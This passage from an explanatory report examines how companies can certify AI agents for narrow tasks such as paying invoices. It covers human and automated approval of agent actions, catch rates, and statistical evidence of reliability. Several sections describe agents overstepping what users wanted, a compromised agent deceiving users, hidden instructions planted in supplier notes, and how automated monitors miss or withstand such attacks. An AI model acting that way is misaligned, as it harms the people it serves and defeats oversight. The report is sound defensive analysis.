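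Vehicles can also leave their domains unexpectedly. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes how officials may direct a truck onto an alternate route outside its domain. But nobody designs a detour to look like the normal route, and the truck can compare its position with a map.

Fraudsters design invoices to look normal. Someone who knows the invoice agent's conditions could send a typed invoice for £480 in English under a familiar supplier's name. The domain should therefore depend partly on facts the sender cannot control, such as the account number in the supplier file and the warehouse's delivery record. A fraudster who knows about a genuine delivery might still get through, so a certified agent still needs limits on how much it can pay.

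Stopping is also more complicated for software. If the agent stops after the bank has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid, a clerk may pay the supplier twice. The company can avoid most such problems by having the agent complete every domain check before the first irreversible step. It can also give each payment a unique number, so that the payment system refuses a duplicate. Once the bank has sent the payment, the agent should finish updating the record before it stops.

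Stopping a car isn't always safe either, as the Cruise accident showed. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report each month on vehicles that became immobilised. The reports must state whether a car blocked a fire or police station or stopped on railway tracks. A company could similarly record each time its AI agent stops and whether the stop caused a late or duplicate payment.

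A more basic objection is that general-purpose agents have no fixed domain, and vendors sell them for that reason. Such an agent resembles a Level 5 car, which must handle all the conditions a human driver could, according to EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*. Nobody can list every task an office assistant might receive, let alone test it on all of them.

The company can instead certify one use of the agent. The same model might have a certificate for paying typed invoices but none for negotiating contracts. This takes work. A company that uses an agent for 40 processes has to define 40 domains. Bensalem and colleagues say that a company that replaces the model must measure the probabilities again, though it can reuse its test invoices.

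Critics could also say that ordinary software could pay any invoices regular enough to fit a narrow domain. That may be true for a supplier that always uses the same form. But typed English invoices come in hundreds of layouts, and a program that can easily check the currency may still fail to find the order number. The agent is also useful outside the domain, because it can draft unusual payments for a clerk to approve.

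Narrow business processes are a sensible place to start because the company already knows the suppliers and systems involved and has years of past invoices to test with. Dayos has taken a similar approach, letting its agent handle only certain kinds of IT request alone. A company that wants a general assistant can begin by certifying a few common tasks and limit the assistant to reading and drafting for everything else. It can then choose which task to test next by looking at the requests staff had to finish by hand.

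## Whether human approval catches dangerous actions

All four views leave some decisions to a person, and the payment examples mostly assumed that this person catches half of the agent's mistakes. In experiments, people supervising agents have caught anywhere from under 10% to about 75% of bad actions, depending on what they saw and how common the bad actions were.

### A test with 1,053 people

The largest of these experiments concerned Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving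 it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
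| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. Using both the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had already handled 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain the testers' decline, though people who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to get past 50.

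The study's design is a greater concern than its sampling error, which is only about two percentage points either way with so many testers. The testers' own files and customers were not at risk, so they had less reason to read closely than a clerk who may have to explain a missing £2,000. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that automated review would become the default.

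### Approval as a habit

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99.8% of them if the agent were right 499 times in 500. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach, so these rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

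*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gives more direct evidence of habit. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, over 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents had simply improved. These figures don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

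Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and relying on rules of thumb.

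According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Weber and Taneja's correction rate is ambiguous in the same way.

### Automation complacency

Research on inattentive supervision predates AI agents. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and decision aids. They found that automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, occurs when other tasks compete for their attention. A clerk who approves an agent's payments between phone calls works under these conditions. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely too much on an aid, which leads people to miss problems it did not report or follow its wrong advice.

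Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so telling clerks to pay more attention is unlikely to be enough. Automation bias also affected teams, so requiring a second signature may not help much.

More recent experiments have found similar problems with AI agents. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues put 303 people through scenarios in which a compromised agent deceived its user. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts in the subject were easier to deceive. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, so a company cannot judge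 how well its reviewers catch errors by asking how confident they are.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

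Several things could explain the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%. The session was short, the requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were meant to be refused. Some of the seven were also fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which may not have been a mistake.

In a second group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It picked out ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time. An automated reviewer that refers doubtful cases to a person therefore depends on that person's decision. A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

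### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the reviewer later used in the 1,053-tester study. Claude Code can read files without review. It can also edit files within the project without review, because the user can inspect those changes in the version history. The reviewer checks shell commands, requests to outside services and most other actions.

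The reviewer is a language model with more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data outside, or switching off logs. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning through the decision, which removes most false alarms.

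The automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the file and web page contents because attackers can hide instructions in them.

The reviewer must also judge what the user has authorized. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, telling an invoice agent to "clear the backlog" would not authorize it to release payments that a clerk had put on hold. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

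In its first published test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5%. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so the test could not include overreach that nobody had noticed.

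In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests and found far more misses.

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer by giving it more information about the systems it protects. In tests where the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, this change reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved against attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

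In Trajectory Labs' test of hidden instructions, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when the automated reviewer was on. Those models had already resisted nearly every attack without it, so the test could show little improvement. OpenAI's automated reviewer made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking a person for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation that it can withstand hidden instructions.

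### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

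Users chose their own mode, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A developer about to change a live database may prefer to approve every step, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work.

The flagging could also produce a difference where none exists. Suppose six of every 1,000 sessions cause serious harm in both modes, so the modes are equally safe. If there are 1,000 sessions in each mode and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all 12 harmful sessions, serious harm appears in 6% of flagged manual sessions but only 2.4% of flagged automated ones.

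Another difficulty is that the grader is a model and may overlook the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer, which would make automated sessions look safer than they were.

The evidence still favours the automated reviewer over a person who approves requests without checking them, but not over a person who reviews them carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that the automated reviewer was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automated review was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

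### Whether agents get too little freedom

People also learn to supervise in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it.

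Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions they prevented. Stepping in is also too late to stop a payment that has already left the bank.

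Anthropic claims that users give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

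Anthropic also mentions a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that task difficulty and working time are not directly comparable. The success rate is another problem, because a company would be unlikely to leave an agent alone with a job it gets wrong half the time.

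Usage data can show what people allow, when they step in and how both change with experience. Showing that the agent is competent would also require data on how often its unsupervised work was right. A user who stops checking leaves much the same record whether the agent has improved or the user has become careless. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more satisfied users in the experienced group.

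*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, has the same difficulty. Anthropic used a model to judge success from signs in the transcripts, such as passing tests or a user's confirmation, but could not observe whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. In accounting, a payment to the wrong account can look successful until the supplier who should have been paid complains.

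How much freedom an agent should have also depends on the kind of work. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, appeared irreversible. Users may be right to give agents more freedom with code they can test and restore, but that doesn't justify giving them the same freedom with payments.

### What a check is worth

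The catch rates from the 1,053-tester study can replace the earlier assumption that a reviewer catches half of the agent's mistakes. In the table, the agent gets one payment in 500 and one change of bank details in 5,000 wrong, with losses of £2,000 and £200,000 respectively, as before.

| Share of mistakes caught | Average saving per payment | Average saving per change of bank details |
|---|---|---|
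| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | £0.20 | £2.00 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | £0.54 | £5.44 |
| 50% (earlier assumption) | £2.00 | £20.00 |
| 89% (automated reviewer) | £3.56 | £35.60 |

At £1 a check, a reviewer who performs like the average tester loses the company 46p on every payment. That reviewer would save money only if the agent got more than about one payment in 270 wrong. A reviewer who caught 89% of the wrong payments would save the company a net £2.56 per check. If that reviewer also blocked 0.4% of correct payments, and each of those blocks cost £50, the saving would fall by about 20p.

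The company would also gain very little by having someone like the average tester repeat the automated reviewer's work. In the study, people caught an extra six dangerous commands in 1,053. A second check that effective would save about 2p per payment.

Checking changes of bank details is worthwhile at every catch rate in the table, but it may give little protection. A clerk who catches 13.6% of the mistakes costs £500 a year and reduces the expected loss from £20,000 to £17,280. The company should keep the check but not rely on it to stop the next wrong change.

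These catch rates are for computer commands and may differ for payments. A dangerous command can look alarming, but a wrong account number looks like any other. An automated reviewer would have the same difficulty unless it could compare the number with the supplier file. A company therefore has to test its own reviewers, human or automated, by planting errors and measuring how many they catch.

### What makes approval worth having

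The number of requests is the easiest thing for the company to change. If all 30,000 payments a year needed approval, a clerk would handle about 120 requests each working day. If only the 5,000 payments above £500 needed it, the clerk would handle about 20. Fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions, though. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw ten requests did no better than those who saw all 18, but the sessions were too short to show what happens after months of approvals.

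Reviewing whole plans also reduces the number of decisions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than single commands. A plan can reveal a problem that isn't visible in its last step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example from invoicing. A user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the auditor the report. The recipient and file name are correct, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

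Hossain and colleagues tested how much this information helps. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
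| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. It made no difference for violations that depended on several steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

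The extra refusals could be expensive in an accounts department. If a clerk blocked 14.2% of correct payments and each block cost £50, the loss would be about £7 per payment, far more than the check could save. The volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, though, because half of the requests were unsafe. A clerk who sees one wrong payment in 500 would probably refuse fewer correct payments, but might also miss more of the wrong ones.

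Unclear approval requests have contributed to real failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved approval requests that did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

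The reviewer's knowledge also matters. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a model rated how well users understood their task. When a session ran into trouble, expert users still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. But Li and colleagues found that expertise does not always protect against deception.

This suggests that the accounts department should give a clerk who knows the suppliers a short daily list of large payments and changes of bank details to review before starting other work. If the clerk still misses most of the errors planted as a test, the company should limit how much it can lose on those payments instead of adding more requests for approval.

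## How much evidence it takes to show competence

If reviewers miss many errors, a company has to rely more on the agent being right, so it needs to know how many correct payments are enough to show the agent is competent.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent gets a fraction p of payments wrong, and an error in one payment has no bearing on the next. The chance that n payments in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is high, so such a run is evidence against high values of p. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

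(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This means that an agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the n trials 95% of the time or more, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

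The company therefore needs about 15,000 payments without an error to show that its agent gets at most one payment in 5,000 wrong. At 30,000 payments a year, that takes six months. Showing the same for changes of bank details takes 30 years, because the company makes only 500 a year. A company about half its size, with 300 payments and five changes of bank details a week, would need 50 weeks for the payments and about 58 years for the changes.

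One in 5,000 is only an example of a standard. Under the earlier checking rule, a check stops paying for itself when p falls below c/(d × L), so the number of clean trials needed before dropping it is

n ≈ 3 × d × L / c.

With checks at £1 each, the formula gives these results for the larger company:

| Check the company wants to drop | Error rate it must show | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
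|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, with a reviewer who catches half the errors | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| Payments, with a perfect reviewer | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 10 weeks |
| Bank details, with a perfect reviewer | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,200 years |
| The same, with the loss limited to £500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 3 years |

The evidence needed grows in proportion to the possible loss, but companies usually take their most dangerous actions least often, so the actions that need the strongest proof often have the fewest trials. Limiting the loss, for example by holding payments to a new account until the supplier confirms it, helps more than waiting for more trials.

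An agent that gets one payment in 5,000 wrong has only a 5% chance of making 15,000 without an error, but even one that gets one in 50,000 wrong would fail this test about a quarter of the time. If the agent makes a single error, the company can extend the trial to about 23,700 payments and still reach the same bound, provided there are no more errors. It should not keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run, because an agent that gets one in 5,000 wrong would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

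Missed errors weaken the bound too. If a clerk catches only a share d of the errors, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). After 15,000 payments without a correction, a clerk who catches 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, has shown only that the agent gets at most one payment in 680 wrong. A trial therefore needs a better check than everyday approval, such as comparing each payment with the supplier's statement of account.

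### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

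t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion without failing, which would take over 100,000 years on one machine. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that has made 15,000 payments without an error has a 75% chance of making the next 5,000 without one.

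An observer with good reasons to trust the program could start with a more favourable opinion. Littlewood and Strigini examined reasons such as good engineering practice, mathematical proof and the record of similar products, and found that none justified such extreme confidence. For example, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a vendor's last eight models all met a company's standard, the company could therefore be 90% confident that the ninth will too, assuming it is similar to the earlier ones.

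Correcting an agent after each mistake brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from the testing of a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare and take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then the clean run before the repair is poor evidence about the program after it.

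In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main conclusion but denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the results are judged correctly. For instance, a company could replay 15,000 old invoices through its agent in a day, but it would need to know the right payment for each one. If it used its clerks' payments as the answer key and 15 of them were wrong, an agent that made the same 15 mistakes would get a perfect score.

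*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the formula behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate shows that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's injury figures are based on 56.7 million driverless miles, about a fifth of the distance required.

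Kalra and Paddock point out that real cars will eventually kill someone, so a run with no deaths is a best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths. If its cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate as low as the one reported for human drivers. An accounts department can likewise learn faster about an agent from its near misses, such as account numbers that it copied wrongly but the payment system refused. That works only if near misses and costly errors have the same causes, which they may not, since an agent that copies numbers perfectly may still be fooled by a forged letter.

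### Errors that come in groups

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini agrees with the conclusion of the RAND calculation but points out that it also depends on conditions staying the same. A car's record is weaker evidence of its future performance if the car, or the way people use it, changes. Changing the model inside an agent raises the same problem, which is one reason certificates need renewal.

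Test cases are not independent when they resemble each other. Suppose the 15,000 test invoices come from 150 suppliers, 100 from each, and each supplier uses a single layout for all its invoices. If the agent reads one invoice from a supplier correctly, it will probably read the other 99 correctly too, so they add little evidence.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty when they interview many people in one village, and they have a rough correction for it. Let g be the number of payments in each group and s the correlation between errors in the same group. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that each group is either all right or all wrong. The effective number of trials is

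n′ = n / (1 + (g − 1) × s).

With a correlation of 0.1, the 15,000 payments count as only 15,000/10.9, or about 1,400, independent payments. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 460.

| Correlation within a supplier's invoices | Effective trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | About 7,500 | About 1 in 2,500 |
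| 0.1 | About 1,400 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1 | 150 | 1 in 50 |

A more concrete calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose errors come only from a few awkward suppliers, whose layouts make the agent get one invoice in ten wrong. A hundred invoices from such a supplier would almost certainly include an error, so the trial shows that none of the 150 suppliers was awkward. By the rule of three, at most one supplier in 50 is awkward, so at most one payment in 500 is wrong.

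The correction is crude, because errors can cluster in other ways that reduce the evidence less. If the trial is clean, the company also has no errors from which to measure the correlation and must estimate it from earlier mistakes. The formula still suggests that testing fewer invoices from each supplier is more efficient. Ten invoices from each of the 150 suppliers make only 1,500 payments, but at the same correlation they count as about 790, which is more than half the evidence for a tenth of the work.

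Copies of one model also make related mistakes. Suppose an agent misses one forged invoice in 100, and a second copy checks its work. If their mistakes were independent, only one forgery in 10,000 would get past both. If the second copy misses half of the forgeries the first missed, one in 200 gets through. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so we can't simply multiply their reliabilities.

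A checker from another vendor should help, though less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so a smudged invoice that confuses one model is more likely than a clean one to confuse another.

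### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, looks like a cheaper source of evidence because someone else has already run it. But most benchmarks report only the average share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in February 2026, argue that reliability has four dimensions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

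- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Each dimension has several measures. For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times, finds the success rate q, and calculates

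(2q − 1)².

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent handles the same refund request five times and gets it right three times. Then q is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. Four successes out of five would score 0.36, and five out of five would score 1. (Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early version of the paper, so older figures may differ.)

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their runs on five tasks. One succeeds three times out of five on every task and scores 0.04. The other scores 1 because it always completes three of the tasks and always fails the other two. The company can use the second agent for those three tasks and give the other two to a clerk. But consistent failure raises the score as much as consistent success, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

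The 15 models came from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5), Google (up to Gemini 3.5 Flash) and Anthropic (up to Claude Opus 4.7). Besides repeating the tasks, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each one in five ways, made tools fail with a 20% probability, and changed the format of data. After each task, they also asked the agents how confident they were.

Most agents handled failed tools and new formats well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. For example, an invoice agent might handle a fault in the payment system but make a mistake when a clerk writes "settle" instead of "pay".

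Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones is harder. An agent that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every invoice is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a clerk choose which invoices to check. Models generally got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in the customer-service tasks but not in the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company therefore can't assume a newer agent will be better at flagging its own doubtful payments.

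Newer models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They accept that this would be unnecessary for an agent that never makes a mistake, but they argue that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They also want the standard to rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

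Their study is limited because it used only one software setup for each benchmark and relied on a model to judge safety. They also minimized randomness in the models' word choices where possible, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

The benchmarks are also far too small to reveal rare errors. Five runs of 26 customer-service tasks make 130 trials, so even a perfect score would show only that the agent fails less than about once in 43 attempts. If the repeated runs added no new information, that limit would rise to about once in nine attempts.

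Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply that definition to general-purpose agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks the agent will face, or under what conditions it will face them. A company with a narrow domain, such as typed invoices in pounds, can settle all three.

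The company still has to decide how to count requests for help. Pan and colleagues treat an agent as reliable when it notices that it lacks information and turns to a person. By that definition, an agent that sent every invoice to a clerk would have a perfect record, so the company should also report how many invoices the agent finishes.

### How the required success rate changes the result

An agent can look very competent or barely competent depending on how often it has to succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task, mostly by paying people to do it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine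 learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from how long the task takes a person.

The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%. Both measure how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can safely work alone.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours. With either 50% figure, raising the required success rate to 80% shortens the horizon by more than 90%.

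No company would accept one wrong payment in five, though. Extending the curve through the two February figures to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about nine seconds, but that is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A test designed around 50% success can't show whether an agent gets 999 payments in 1,000 right.

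The newest figures are even less exact. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

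A horizon also combines jobs that an agent always completes with jobs that it never completes. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can find out which of these groups its own job belongs to only by testing the agent on that job.

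### Testing an agent on the company's own work

The company can run the agent alongside its clerks without letting the agent's decisions take effect. A clerk pays each invoice as usual, the agent separately records what it would have paid, and a program lists the differences. In six months the company gets 15,000 comparisons without risking any money. Someone has to investigate each difference, because the error may be the clerk's. If both make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

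Running an agent alongside people also doesn't show what its actions would have led to. If the agent would have asked a supplier about a missing order number, nobody sees the supplier's reply or what the agent would have done with it. Developers of driverless cars have a similar problem when a safety driver takes over. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse the incident afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed.

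The company can plant cases of rare events. The earlier seeded checks tested whether a clerk noticed the agent's mistakes, but the company can also test the agent by sending it forged requests to change bank details. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which engineers call accelerated testing, to find rare but severe failures sooner.

Suppose the company plants 500 varied forgeries, in a test where no change takes effect, and the agent rejects them all. By the rule of three, the agent would accept at most one forgery in about 167. If one in 100 requests in actual use is forged, then forgeries lead to at most one wrong change in about 16,700 requests. Gathering evidence that strong from ordinary requests would take about 100 years. The result depends on the guess that one request in 100 is forged, and on the planted forgeries being as convincing as real ones. It also doesn't cover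 kinds of fraud the company hasn't thought of, or genuine requests that the agent gets wrong.

A limited release lets the agent act for real on a small scale. The company might let it pay invoices of up to £50 from 20 suppliers. Even if it got one in 500 wrong, 3,000 such payments would lose the company no more than £300 on average. The company would also discover problems that only real payments cause, such as a supplier's system rejecting the payment reference. But small invoices may be simpler than large ones, and fraudsters have less reason to forge them. The company learns of some errors only when a supplier complains weeks later, so it should wait before counting a payment as correct.

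Driverless cars present a similar choice. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) observes that the cars might improve faster, and save more lives overall, if people allowed them on the road before they were fully proven. But a bad early crash could cause a public backlash that stops the industry. An accounts department has an easier decision because it can limit what an early mistake costs.

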